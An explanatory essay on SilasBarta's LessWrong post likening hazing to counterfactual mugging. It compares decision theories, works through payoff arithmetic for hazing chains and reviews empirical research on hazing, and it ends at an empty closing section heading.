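# SilasBarta's "Hazing as Counterfactual Mugging?" and everyday Newcomb-like problems

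## What is counterfactual mugging, and how does the post turn it into a problem about hazing?

"Hazing as Counterfactual Mugging?" is a short post by the user SilasBarta on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often write about rational choice. Hazing is the abuse that some student clubs, military units and sports teams inflict on new members. SilasBarta asks whether you should abuse the next newcomer if the people who joined before you abused you, and offers this as a real-life version of counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about whether to pay for the sake of a reward you already know you won't get.

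Counterfactual mugging is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent (anyone or anything that makes choices) should choose when the results are uncertain or depend on what others do. Decision theorists often argue using invented cases, and SilasBarta writes for readers who already know several of them.

### Nesov's puzzle

Vladimir Nesov set out the puzzle on LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts perfectly and never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. Because the coin landed tails, Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. You will not meet Omega again, and your choice will have no other consequences. The question is whether you pay.

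With the coin already on the ground, paying costs $100 and buys nothing. Nesov's case for paying starts a moment earlier, before the toss, when both results were equally likely. Someone who would pay could then expect

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950.

Someone who would refuse to pay gets $0 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Before the toss, being a payer is therefore worth $4,950 more than being a refuser. But every payer whom Omega asks for money ends up $100 poorer.

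The problem would be easy if you knew about the game in advance. You could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you ever refuse to give Omega $100, which would make paying cheaper than refusing. Decision theorists call this precommitment, and hardly anyone disputes that you should do it if you can. Nesov rules it out by having you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you would pay only if your own reasoning led you to.

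One commenter defended paying by imagining the other outcome. Suppose Omega tells you that the coin landed heads and that you would have received $10,000, except that it predicted you would refuse to pay after tails. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Both outcomes were equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person, and wanting that means little unless you pay when asked. Another commenter replied that the outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed and you have lost. The two agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether to use the probabilities you had before the toss or the ones you have now.

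Another objection concerns how far back you should go when choosing a disposition. A commenter imagined No-mega, who is as honest as Omega and gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If you have a chance *p* of meeting No-mega and a chance 1 − *p* of meeting Omega, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is the better disposition only if *p* is below about one third. The natural answer is that you have met Omega and seen no sign of No-mega. But you learned that after the beginning, and a sceptic can ask why you may use the news that Omega exists and must ignore the news that the coin fell tails. Defenders of paying replied that they don't need to use information selectively, because even before you learn anything, you have no reason to think that Omega accompanied by No-mega is as likely as Omega alone. This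 is a fair reply to the example, but it makes the case for paying depend on what you would have believed before you learned anything, which is harder to determine than the odds of a coin.

### The related puzzles

Newcomb's problem is the oldest of the neighbouring cases. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that one, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both. Philosophers still disagree about the answer after fifty-seven years of debate, by the count in Neal (2026), *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*.

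In the transparent version, you can see into both boxes before you choose. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit this version to Gary Drescher and ask what you should do when you see the million.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with psychological twins in separate rooms who know that they reason the same way. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

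In Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named for the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in a desert. A driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver has no way to enforce the bargain but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the hitchhiker means to keep it. Should the hitchhiker pay after reaching the city?

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker's problem has the same structure as the transparent version of Newcomb's. In both, someone gives you a large benefit based on a prediction, and you then decide whether to give up $1,000 that you could keep. The hitchhiker who pays is alive, and the person who leaves the $1,000 gets a million. In counterfactual mugging, the person who pays Omega has received nothing and never will, and this difference matters for hazing.

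All of these are Newcomb-like problems because your choice is linked to the outcome by something other than its effects, such as a prediction of your choice or another person's similar reasoning.

### Four ways of choosing

Two decision rules dominate the academic literature. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news about the world.

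Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference between EDT and CDT in two formulas. Let *A* be the act and *U* the utility, a number for how much the agent values the result. A follower of EDT picks the act *a* that maximizes E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility among agents who in fact do *a*. A follower of CDT picks the act that maximizes E(*U*(*a*)), where *U*(*a*) is the utility an agent would have if an outside intervention set the act to *a*. For smoking, the first formula compares smokers with non-smokers as they are, while the second compares a world in which everyone smokes with one in which nobody does.

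Followers of EDT and CDT choose differently in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that you take one box and $11,000 given that you take both, so a follower of EDT takes one. A follower of CDT takes both, reasoning that the contents are already fixed and that the second box adds $1,000 whatever they are.

EDT also has an embarrassing case. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes an invented gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, which chewing gum mildly protects against. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among people without it, 8% and 11% do. Chewing therefore lowers the risk of death whether or not you have the gene. But it is also a sign that you have the gene, so a follower of EDT refuses gum to avoid that bad news.

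Yudkowsky's solution is timeless decision theory (TDT), in which you take into account what you have observed, then choose as if you were setting the output of every instance of your decision procedure. A predictor who models your reasoning accurately runs something like an instance of that procedure, and so does a psychological twin, but a gene does not. Someone who follows TDT therefore takes one box, cooperates with the twin and chews the gum.

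Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what LessWrong members later called updateless decision theory (UDT). A follower of UDT picks the policy, or rule for what to do in each possible situation, that looks best before taking any observation into account, and then follows it. In Dai's original version, the agent chose each response separately, but in a later revision it chooses among whole policies. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, shows with an example why the revision was necessary. Someone tosses a coin, shows you the result and lets you pick $10 or $20, but pays you only if you would have picked the same sum after the other result. An agent who chooses each response separately can get stuck on $10, because each choice of $10 looks right given the other, while an agent who compares whole policies takes $20.

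Counterfactual mugging was Dai's first worked example. Dai wrote the game as a few lines of computer code that can run with either result of the coin, and had the agent choose the answer with the best average balance over both runs. The agent pays as long as Omega's predictions are accurate enough. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse when Omega asks, although according to the wiki entry both would agree to pay if asked early enough. A follower of CDT would have to be asked before Omega examines them, because a later commitment could not cause the prediction. It is less clear what followers of TDT would do. They first accept that the coin fell tails, which seems to remove the $10,000 from consideration, and in 2009 Yudkowsky listed the puzzle among those that TDT had not solved.

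### The Hazing Problem

Readers of Nesov's post looked for an example closer to ordinary life than a perfect predictor who hands out money. One of them proposed a lottery with a $10,000 prize and $100 tickets, in which all but two of the tickets have been sold and have lost. You are out when the seller calls, so your neighbour Bob buys one of the last two for you with his own money, and it loses. A second reader said you owe Bob the $100. Others pointed out that nothing makes Bob's giving you a winning ticket depend on your willingness to repay him for a losing one, and that Bob is a friend whose goodwill is worth having. Keeping his goodwill is an ordinary reason to pay, which the puzzle is supposed to exclude.

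SilasBarta removes the money and Omega from the problem. The post says this is meant to make problems in decision theory more relevant, and it refers readers to Drescher's book *Good and Real* for earlier discussion. The book contains a closely related puzzle, a form of Newcomb's problem with two simulations of the agent, in which the large box turns out to be empty and Drescher argues that you should leave the $1,000 anyway. The version with a coin and a request for $100 is Nesov's.

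In what SilasBarta calls the Hazing Problem, agents follow one another in time, and each decides whether to haze the next. No agent can impose any penalty on the one before. That rule keeps out the ordinary motive of deterrence: nothing that agent *n* does can reach back and make agent *n* − 1 sorry. Every agent *n* has the same preferences, from best to worst:

1. Agent *n* − 1 does not haze you.
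2. Agent *n* − 1 hazes you, and you haze agent *n* + 1.
3. Agent *n* − 1 hazes you, and you do not haze agent *n* + 1.

You are agent *n*, and agent *n* − 1 has hazed you. Should you haze agent *n* + 1?

SilasBarta ranks the three outcomes without attaching numbers to them, and does not explain why a hazed agent would rather pass the abuse on than stop it. The post also gives no preferences for an agent who escaped hazing and now has a newcomer to deal with, so it leaves open how the practice begins.

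SilasBarta says hazing resembles counterfactual mugging in two ways. One is that agents do worse on average if they let their decision depend on whether someone hazed them, however large the gap between second and third place. If hazing is under way and every agent follows the rule "haze if hazed", each ends up in second place. If every agent had followed the rule "never haze", each would have been in first place. Third place does not occur under either rule, so how bad it is does not affect the comparison. The likeness to Nesov's puzzle is looser here than it looks. Payers in the puzzle lose $100 half the time, and it would be better to be a refuser if Omega asked for more than $10,000, but in a chain where nobody ever hazes, no one has to make a sacrifice.

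The other similarity is that you decide from a losing branch, and your decision bears on the other branches. "Branch" here means one way the situation could have turned out, and does not imply many worlds. Learning that agent *n* − 1 hazed you is like learning that the coin fell tails. Refusing to haze drops you from second place to third in your preferences, just as paying Omega leaves you $100 down, and the better branch is the one in which agent *n* − 1 left you alone. In Nesov's puzzle, a prediction connects your decision to the better branch. The chain of agents has no predictor, so the connection has to come from correlated decisions, meaning choices that tend to match because the agents reason alike. SilasBarta's set-up gives the agents the same preferences but does not say that they reason alike, which the comparison requires.

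SilasBarta anticipates the objection that a coin toss is random and a decision to haze is not. One answer is that some versions of counterfactual mugging don't involve chance. Nesov added a postscript in which the coin is deterministic, so that tails was in effect the only possible result, and another version replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. The other answer is that an agent's limited knowledge blurs the distinction anyway, since a newcomer who cannot tell what an older member will do is as uncertain as someone waiting for a coin to land. Both answers work against the objection about randomness, but neither addresses the fact that a coin's result doesn't depend on how you reason, while agent *n* − 1 was recently in your position and had the same decision to make.

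SilasBarta does not explain why groups haze or discuss precommitment. He states flatly that a follower of UDT would not haze and a follower of CDT would, but he is unsure about EDT and calls the verdict on TDT questionable. The post ends by asking readers whether the two problems are really similar and whether the comparison is useful.

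## Should an agent who has been hazed haze the next one?

SilasBarta expects followers of UDT, and probably those of TDT, to refuse. He expects followers of CDT, and probably those of EDT, to haze. To compare their reasons, suppose an agent whom nobody hazes gets 0, a hazed agent who hazes the next one gets −9, and a hazed agent who refuses to gets −10. There are ten agents, and an outsider hazes the first. The tenth also has a newcomer to deal with, but the averages below cover only the ten. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the calculations that use them don't come from SilasBarta or the commenters.

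### The four verdicts

A follower of CDT hazes. Agent *n* − 1 has already hazed them, nothing they do now can change that, and hazing leaves them with −9 rather than −10. The same reasoning applies in Parfit's hitchhiker, where, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain, a follower of CDT who has reached the city sees nothing more to gain by paying the driver.

Advance promises work differently in hazing than in the hitchhiker's problem, though. A hitchhiker who follows CDT would sign a binding contract in the desert, because the driver would then offer the lift. But a CDT agent about to join the hazing chain would not sign a private pledge never to haze. The pledge has no influence on agent *n* − 1, so it can only lower the signer's payoff from −9 to −10. It is worth signing only if it also binds the agents who came before. Counterfactual mugging is like the hitchhiker's problem in this respect, because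 a CDT agent, if asked early enough, would agree to pay Omega without anyone else having to sign.

A follower of EDT also hazes. Yudkowsky and Soares's EDT formula averages over cases that match everything you have observed, including that agent *n* − 1 hazed you. In those cases, hazing gives −9 and not hazing gives −10, so you haze. SilasBarta gives this argument but says he isn't sure of it. It is correct on the standard formula. The comparison leaves out the payoff of 0 because no hazed agent can get it. If you had to decide before learning whether you would be hazed, EDT could favor refusing, because your refusal would suggest that agents like you refuse, and so that agent *n* − 1 probably won't haze you.

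A follower of UDT compares rules before learning anything. If all ten agents follow "haze if hazed", the outsider's abuse passes down the whole chain and the average is −9. If all ten follow "never haze", the first agent gets −10, the other nine get 0, and the average is −1. So the follower of UDT refuses to haze. In the terms of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the chain is a program that calls the same decision procedure up to ten times, so changing the procedure's answer changes it in every call. The verdict requires agents who reason alike. It also assumes, though the post doesn't say so, that you judge the rules as someone who might have been any of the ten.

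SilasBarta imagines a follower of TDT arguing that if agents in your position thought it best to stop, agent *n* − 1 would have stopped, and you would not be in your position. You would therefore never suffer the loss from stopping, so you can count it as zero and compare −9 with 0. This works for nine of the ten agents. It fails for agent 1, who does lose by stopping, because the outsider would have hazed agent 1 whatever the ten of them thought about hazing.

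### How costly can stopping be?

In the example, the gap between second and third place is only 1. To test the post's claim that refusing is better on average whatever the size of the gap, let −*h* be the value of being hazed and hazing, and let stopping cost a further *g*. If all *N* agents haze, the average is −*h*. If all refuse, only the first agent suffers and the average is −(*h* + *g*)/*N*. Refusing gives the better average only when

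*g* < (*N* − 1)*h*.

With ten agents and *h* = 9, refusal has a better average outcome than hazing only if the extra harm from stopping is below 81. If it were 100, because the older members severely beat anyone who breaks with tradition, refusal would average −10.9 and hazing would still average −9. With only two agents, the limit falls to 9.

So the size of the gap matters in any finite chain that an outsider starts. It stops mattering only if the chain is infinite, because one agent's sacrifice, however large, is then spread over infinitely many others. If nobody hazes the first agent and unhazed agents don't haze newcomers, the claim instead fails because "haze if hazed" and "never haze" both give everyone 0.

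If outsiders keep interfering, "never haze" does better only when the extra loss from stopping, *g*, is below some limit, even in a very long chain. Suppose outsiders haze a fraction *f* of the agents, whatever the members do. Under "haze if hazed", everyone after the first incident is hazed, so the average payoff approaches −*h*. Under "never haze", it is −*f*(*h* + *g*). The limit on *g* is again 81 if outsiders haze one agent in ten, and 9 if they haze every other agent.

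This correction weakens the post's claim but improves its analogy. Like Nesov's puzzle, a chain that starts with an outsider requires someone to make a sacrifice that can be too large to be worthwhile.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

According to the most detailed comment on the post, the Hazing Problem is much closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to counterfactual mugging for a follower of TDT. The argument depends on what counts as another instance of your decision. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky illustrates this idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both multiply 123 by 456. If you see 56,088 on the first, you know what the second shows, even though no signal has passed between them.

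Agents who reason alike are like the calculators. Suppose agent *n* − 1 is similar enough to you that you would cooperate with them in a prisoner's dilemma. Then their decision about you was an earlier run of your decision about agent *n* + 1, so if you imagine refusing to haze, you have to imagine that they refused too. The commenter adds that you have to imagine everyone refusing, since it makes no sense to picture agents 1 to *n* − 2 hazing as before and agent *n* − 1 stopping.

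The comment matters because counterfactual mugging has no such earlier decision. The usual view on LessWrong is that a follower of TDT, having accepted that the coin fell tails, does not pay Omega. But one reply in the LessWrong thread *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* calls TDT underspecified and reports that Nesov thinks you can set it up by hand to pay, while others are sceptical. For instance, if Omega makes its prediction by simulating you, and you can't tell whether you are the simulation, your answer might decide whether the real you gets $10,000, which gives a follower of TDT a reason to pay. However, the thread also records a consensus that the puzzle is a fairly good argument for choosing UDT over TDT, which it would not be if followers of both theories paid.

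SilasBarta noticed that if the Hazing Problem is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, and followers of TDT keep their $100, then they should also haze. He wanted to say both that the problems are equivalent and that followers of TDT would refuse to haze, which is why he called his verdict questionable. The commenter agrees that they would refuse but rejects the claim that the problems are equivalent.

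The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows how a possibility you have ruled out can still matter to your decision. You see a million dollars in the large box, so you know it isn't empty. But the predictor filled it based on a model of your decision, so to imagine taking both boxes, you have to imagine that the model also took both and the box was empty. In the same way, a hazed agent who imagines not hazing the next one can imagine a past in which nobody hazed them, provided that agent *n* − 1 reasons as they do. Real members of a club may or may not be that similar. In counterfactual mugging, the coin doesn't reason, so imagining a different decision gives you no reason to imagine that it landed heads.

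### Does it matter that you move second?

Another commenter thought this was silly because agent *n* already knows what agent *n* − 1 did, as if one prisoner had heard the other's answer before choosing. The TDT argument for cooperation seemed to need two prisoners in the same position. Someone replied that followers of TDT do what they would have wanted to commit to. You cooperate because you want the other prisoner to cooperate, and a prisoner who reasons like you has no reason to do so if you would defect after hearing that they had cooperated.

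The objector recognised this as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the driver now picks up everyone and is mute. The driver can no longer read the hitchhiker's intentions, so only the similarity between them connects the lift with the payment. The objector also noted a difference relevant to hazing: the younger generation can't give anything back to the older one. In a prisoner's dilemma played in turns, the first player cooperates hoping for cooperation in return. But agent *n* − 1 gets nothing from agent *n*, whatever agent *n* does. Agent *n* − 1's only possible reason to refrain from hazing is that agent *n* − 2 reasoned the same way, and agent *n* − 2 would in turn need agent *n* − 3 to have done so.

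An objector asked whether the second player would cooperate even if the first had defected. The answer was no, and that the second player should defect even if the first is a "cooperating rock", which cooperates whatever anyone else would do. The argument for cooperating applies only when the first player is a sufficiently similar follower of TDT, and such a player would not have defected. The objector accepted this.

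This answer works for the prisoner's dilemma, but it causes trouble for the refusal to haze. Agent *n* − 1 has hazed you. If agents who reason like you refuse to haze, then agent *n* − 1 doesn't reason like you and is, for your purposes, a hazing rock, so you gain nothing by refusing. But if you haze for that reason, agent *n* − 1 may be just like you after all, and you would both have done better with a rule of refusing.

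A follower of TDT can avoid circular reasoning by asking how likely it is, even now, that agent *n* − 1's decision was an earlier run of their own. Call that probability *s*. Refusing is then worth −(1 − *s*)(*h* + *g*) and hazing is worth −*h*, so refusing is better when *s* is greater than *g*/(*h* + *g*). With the numbers above, a probability of just over one in ten is enough. If refusing were as bad for the agent as being hazed (*g* = *h*), the probability would have to be over one half.

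Wolfgang Schwarz uses a similar chain of fathers and sons to criticise functional decision theory (FDT) in *On Functional Decision Theory*. FDT is Yudkowsky and Soares's later theory, in which you choose as if you were settling what your decision procedure outputs wherever it runs. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he might well not exist, so he follows FDT, has children and is miserable. Someone in his place who follows CDT has no children and is happier.

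In January 2019 a commenter asked Schwarz how such a family could begin. If each father has children because his own father did, the first ancestor has no such reason and so would have no children. Schwarz replied that the case is possible because he had meant the father's choice to be likely, not certain, to match the son's. He added that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in it. In *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 1*, a LessWrong member called Heighn calls the original case unfair and changes it so that father and son both follow whichever theory is being tested. In that version, followers of FDT have children and live, and followers of CDT never exist.

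Heighn's version matches SilasBarta's comparison of a whole chain of refusers with a whole chain of hazers. One objection to it is that you already exist, so your choice can't affect whether you do. Heighn's side can answer that if father and son always choose alike, your existence only proves that you will have children. The same inference helps Heighn's side less in the Hazing Problem, because if you and agent *n* − 1 always choose alike, the fact that they hazed you proves that you will haze.

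### What does an unhazed agent want?

One commenter instead applied standard game theory and pointed out that the outcome depends on whether an unhazed agent would like to haze, which SilasBarta's ranking doesn't specify. Suppose nobody hazes the first agent. If unhazed agents even slightly prefer to leave newcomers alone, the first agent doesn't haze the second, so the second is also unhazed and leaves the third alone, and nobody ever hazes anyone. If they even slightly prefer to haze, the first agent hazes the second, who would then rather haze the third than stop, and the hazing continues down the chain.

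The commenter says that each case has only one Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In the first case it would be "haze if and only if hazed", and in the second it would be "always haze".

That is right about the outcome but wrong about the strategies. Where unhazed agents prefer to leave newcomers alone, agents 2 to 10 are never hazed, so what they plan to do if hazed doesn't affect anyone's result. Any combination of those plans is an equilibrium, which gives 2⁹ = 512 equilibria even if no agent chooses at random. "Never haze" is one of them. Singling out "haze if and only if hazed" requires a stricter standard, subgame perfection, under which every player's strategy must be the best available even in situations that play never reaches. The same applies to "always haze" in the other case, where what agents 2 to 10 would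 do if unhazed doesn't matter.

In the peaceful chain, a follower of UDT and a game theorist expect the same behaviour and disagree only about a situation that doesn't arise. If an outsider hazes agent 1, the two expect different behaviour. Agent 1 now gains 1 by abandoning "never haze", so that rule is no longer an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium all ten agents haze.

The commenter noticed that a tiny change in what unhazed agents want could turn a chain with no hazing into one where everyone hazes, and thought this might mean the problem as posed sits at an unstable point, but wasn't sure what it implied for followers of UDT. Some arithmetic suggests that they needn't worry. If an unhazed agent gains *e* by hazing and nobody hazes agent 1, "never haze" still averages 0, while "always haze" averages (*e* − 81)/10, since agent 1 gains *e* and the other nine get −9 each. Under a third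 rule, "haze only if nobody hazed you", hazers and victims alternate and the average is (*e* − 10)/2. A follower of UDT therefore refuses to haze until *e* exceeds 10, the amount a victim loses by being hazed and not hazing the next agent, so a small change in *e* around zero doesn't change its choice.

### Does it help to know your place in the chain?

So far the agents have not known their positions in the chain. Suppose now that they do, that each cares only about their own result, and that all of them follow TDT. Agent 1 knows that an outsider hazed them and that no decision like their own was involved, so agent 1 hazes and gets −9 instead of −10. Agent 2 knows that agent 1 had a reason to haze that came from being first. Agent 1's decision was therefore not an earlier run of agent 2's, so agent 2 hazes too. Agent 3 can reason the same way about agent 2, and so on down to agent 10, much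 as the argument about fathers and sons runs forward from the first ancestor. Everyone gets −9. The agents could resist this argument only by treating the decision as the same one at every position, which agent 1 has no selfish reason to do.

Refusing is easier to justify if the agents don't know their places. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be any of the ten expects −1 from refusing and −9 from hazing. But being hazed is evidence about your place. If you are convinced that everyone refuses and someone hazes you, you should conclude that you are agent 1, the only victim in a chain of refusers, and that you will lose 1 by refusing and gain nothing. A follower of TDT who is less certain that the others refuse can still refuse, as long as the probability of being first is below nine in ten.

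A UDT agent who judged the rules before knowing their place still follows a best rule after learning it. Rules can now depend on an agent's place, but the best ones all have agent 1 refuse to haze. If agent 1 hazes and agent 2 stops, the average falls from −1 to −1.9. So agent 1 accepts −10 instead of −9, despite knowing they are first, because they might have been in any of the other nine places.

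Agent 1's decision to stop is the part of the chain closest to counterfactual mugging. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates problems in which you yourself gain by deciding as you would have decided long ago from problems in which the gain goes to other possible selves, whom you no longer believe in. Counterfactual mugging and agent 1's decision to stop are both of the second kind. Agent 1's decision also depends on where the reasoning starts. A selfish follower of UDT who had known from the beginning that they would be agent 1 would have no other positions in the chain to consider, and would haze.

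## Does the argument apply to people who actually haze?

The case for refusing to haze assumes that the agents reason alike, or at least might. SilasBarta had to defend that assumption in a later LessWrong discussion of Extremely Counterfactual Mugging, which has no coin flip. Omega rewards you if it predicts that you would pay $100 when asked, and asks for the $100 only if it predicts that you would refuse. The question is whether you should pay once Omega has asked.

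This puzzle is closer to hazing than Nesov's is, because Omega's request, unlike a coin toss, reflects how you make decisions. SilasBarta wrote that such puzzles have the same structure as hazing, cycles of abuse and akrasia (acting against your own better judgement). In each case, he wrote, you might have been in a winning branch but have learned that you are in a losing one. If you "scrape out a little more utility" there, you take more than you gain from versions of yourself who might be in winning branches.

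### The objection and the reply

A commenter denied that this holds for hazing. In the puzzle, the person in the better branch is you, as you would have been if Omega had predicted differently, whereas the person who hazed you is someone else. Another person's decision can still be linked to yours if the two are correlated strongly enough, but the commenter thought a hazer's would not be. If so, imagining that you refuse gives you no reason to imagine that the hazer refused too.

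SilasBarta replied that whether the other person is a counterfactual you matters less than whether they are a symmetric version of you, with the same incentives and preferences. He is right that they need not be you, since the psychological twins in the prisoner's dilemma are two people and followers of TDT still cooperate. But the commenter answered that the two people also need the same decision procedure, and that a random hazer was unlikely to be a close match on any of the three. Two club members can want the same things and still choose differently if one follows CDT and the other UDT.

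He also argued that the strength of a correlation depends partly on whether you believe in it, as in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. He didn't elaborate, but the idea is plausible for a group. If all the members think their choices are linked, each gains a reason to refuse to haze, so they may well refuse together. The belief helps a lone newcomer less, because adopting it today doesn't change how last year's members reasoned.

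SilasBarta then conceded that real hazers may be too unlike one another for the argument to work, but he defended it for the idealised chain. He said that even fully correlated agents, who have the link the commenter finds missing in real clubs, could condemn themselves to perpetual hazing by using a decision theory whose answer depends on which branch they have learned they are in. He also said the original post specified full correlation, but it specified only shared preferences.

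So thinking that a particular correlation is weak is different from thinking that only outcomes in the current period matter. The commenter disagrees with SilasBarta about what hazers are like, which evidence could settle. A follower of CDT disagrees with him about how to choose, and would haze even after learning that every member reasons identically. This second dispute continues in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which describes an impasse over functional decision theory, in which critics such as the philosopher William MacAskill treat the theory's advice to make sacrifices for other possible selves as a decisive objection.

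The commenter's objection is also weaker than it looks when newcomers lose little by stopping. With the payoffs used earlier, a follower of TDT would stop if the chance that the previous agent reasons as they do were only slightly more than one in ten, so a close match can be unlikely and still justify stopping. If newcomers would lose much more by stopping, though, few could be confident enough that a stranger reasons as they do.

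### How alike are hazers?

In *Prevalence and Profiling*, Campo, Poulos and Sipple surveyed a random sample of 736 students, 36% of whom had taken part in hazing. Men, varsity athletes, leaders, older students and members of fraternities and sororities were more likely to have done so. Members of a single club may be more alike, though. In *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?*, Cimino and Thomas (2026) suggest that people in similar circumstances tend to have similar intuitions about how to treat newcomers, including how much discomfort to impose.

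Shared intuitions would make members' choices match, but perhaps not in the way SilasBarta's argument requires. An impulse to haze could work like the gene in Yudkowsky's chewing-gum example, which influences people's choices without being a copy of their reasoning. You and the person who hazed you may both have the impulse, but if you overrule yours after thinking about it, that gives you no reason to think they overruled theirs. To conclude that, you would need to know that you both reason about the decision in the same way, which surveys of who hazes don't measure.

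### Do people want to haze if nobody hazed them?

SilasBarta's ranking covers only what hazed agents want to do, yet the preferences of unhazed agents can decide whether a chain of hazing starts. The anthropologist Aldo Cimino proposes a motive for unhazed members in his automatic accrual theory. Lasting groups build up benefits, such as status and protection, that newcomers can enjoy before contributing anything. Older members can't yet tell which newcomers will contribute. According to the theory, people evolved to be hard on newcomers at first because this discouraged people from joining only to take the benefits and leave.

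In *Cross-Cultural and Cross-Organizational Evidence for an Evolved Hazing Motivation*, Cimino, Toyokawa and colleagues (2019) tested the theory with imaginary clubs. They randomly assigned each participant to the Ice Walkers, who practise extreme arctic sports, or the X Association, which exists for social networking. Both clubs already tested applicants' skills and how well they got along with members, and were about to hold their first initiation, which would last six weeks. Participants considered one situation in which outsiders liked and respected new members as soon as they joined, and another in which new members got no such benefit. For each, they rated from 1 to 7 how harsh the initiation should be, how much work it should include and how controlling it should be.

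The participants were 177 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, 99 at Hokkaido University in Japan, 37 members of an American fraternity that hazes and 36 of an American sorority that does not. The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the difference in benefits accounts for, excluding variation due to the other factors in the analysis.

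| Sample | Harshness wanted, no early benefits | Harshness wanted, high early benefits | Effect on harshness | Effect on work | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara students | 3.35 | 4.98 | .36 | .47 | .29 |
| Hokkaido students | 3.38 | 5.65 | .49 | .24 | .19 |
| Hazing fraternity | 3.73 | 5.73 | .55 | .45 | .28 |
| Non-hazing sorority | 2.36 | 3.94 | .39 | .61 | .58 |

Participants in every sample wanted a more severe initiation when newcomers would benefit immediately, and the type of club made no consistent difference. The imaginary club had never had an initiation, so participants were not passing on abuse from it. The Santa Barbara sample also excluded current and former members of fraternities and sororities. The sorority members gave the lowest harshness ratings but reacted to early benefits much as the other participants did.

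However, participants read that the club had already decided to hold an initiation. They chose only how severe to make it, so their answers don't show that they would rather haze than do nothing. Giving a rating of 5 for harshness in an imaginary club is also not the same as being willing to hurt someone.

Cimino and colleagues also cite a real group that began hazing without inheriting the practice. Fans of the television series *The X-Files* ran an online discussion group that they imagined as a character's apartment. Each new member received a numbered couch cushion. Several months after the group began, older members started ordering newcomers to scrub the imaginary apartment and sit on an imaginary block of ice. Newcomers had to wait two weeks for their cushions. The hazing was gentle, but it began without an outsider, whereas the ten-agent chain had an outsider to start it.

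If the theory is right, one agent's refusal to haze protects fewer people than SilasBarta's model suggests. A newcomer who wasn't hazed may still want to haze the next one, because the motive comes from what newcomers stand to gain and doesn't require a history of abuse. Cimino and colleagues expect many groups that don't haze now to drift towards hazing.

### Does being hazed lead to hazing others?

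Being hazed does predict hazing others. Østvik and Rudmin (2001), in *Bullying and Hazing Among Norwegian Army Soldiers*, surveyed 696 soldiers at one base. 158 said that others had hazed them, and 134 said that they had hazed others. The correlation between the two answers was 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. A rough calculation suggests that about 41% of the hazed soldiers hazed others, compared with 13% of the rest. By that estimate, most victims did not haze others, and about half of the hazers had never been hazed. Much of the hazing was mild. 62% of victims described senior soldiers calling them an army word for "greenhorn", while 19% mentioned physical acts such as dumping water in a bed.

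Research on athletes points the same way. *Using Social Cognitive Theory to predict hazing perpetration in athletics* covers 338 athletes from 27 teams at seven universities in Atlantic Canada. Being hazed as a rookie was the strongest predictor of hazing others as a veteran, ahead of sex, attitudes to initiation, how much physical contact the sport involved and a tendency to excuse one's own bad conduct. Together, these factors accounted for nearly half of the variation in hazing. But in *Examining the nature and extent of hazing in Canadian interuniversity sport*, 41% of 358 athletes had been hazed at their current university and only 25% had hazed others there. At least 16% had therefore been hazed there without hazing others, though some may have been rookies who hadn't had the chance.

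None of this proves that being hazed causes people to haze. A team with a strong hazing tradition will haze its rookies and later expect them to haze others, so the tradition could cause both.

Elon University suggests that people who were hazed may pass the abuse on rather than stop it because of a displaced desire for revenge. Victims may also come to see the treatment as normal. *What makes hazing acceptable?* reports that, among 386 Canadian students, those who had taken part in an activity, as hazer or hazed, were more likely to find it acceptable.

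A third possibility comes from a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, which Christopher Kavanagh describes in Sapiens' *How and Why Hazing Evolved*. Some participants had to read obscene words and sexual passages aloud before joining a discussion group. They later rated a deliberately dull discussion more highly than people who had faced a milder initiation or none, perhaps because they wanted to feel that the embarrassment had been worthwhile. Hazed members who feel this way may be glad that someone hazed them, so they may not share SilasBarta's top preference. However, Cimino and Thomas say there is little rigorous evidence that hazing makes groups more united.

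### Penalties, pressure and tradition

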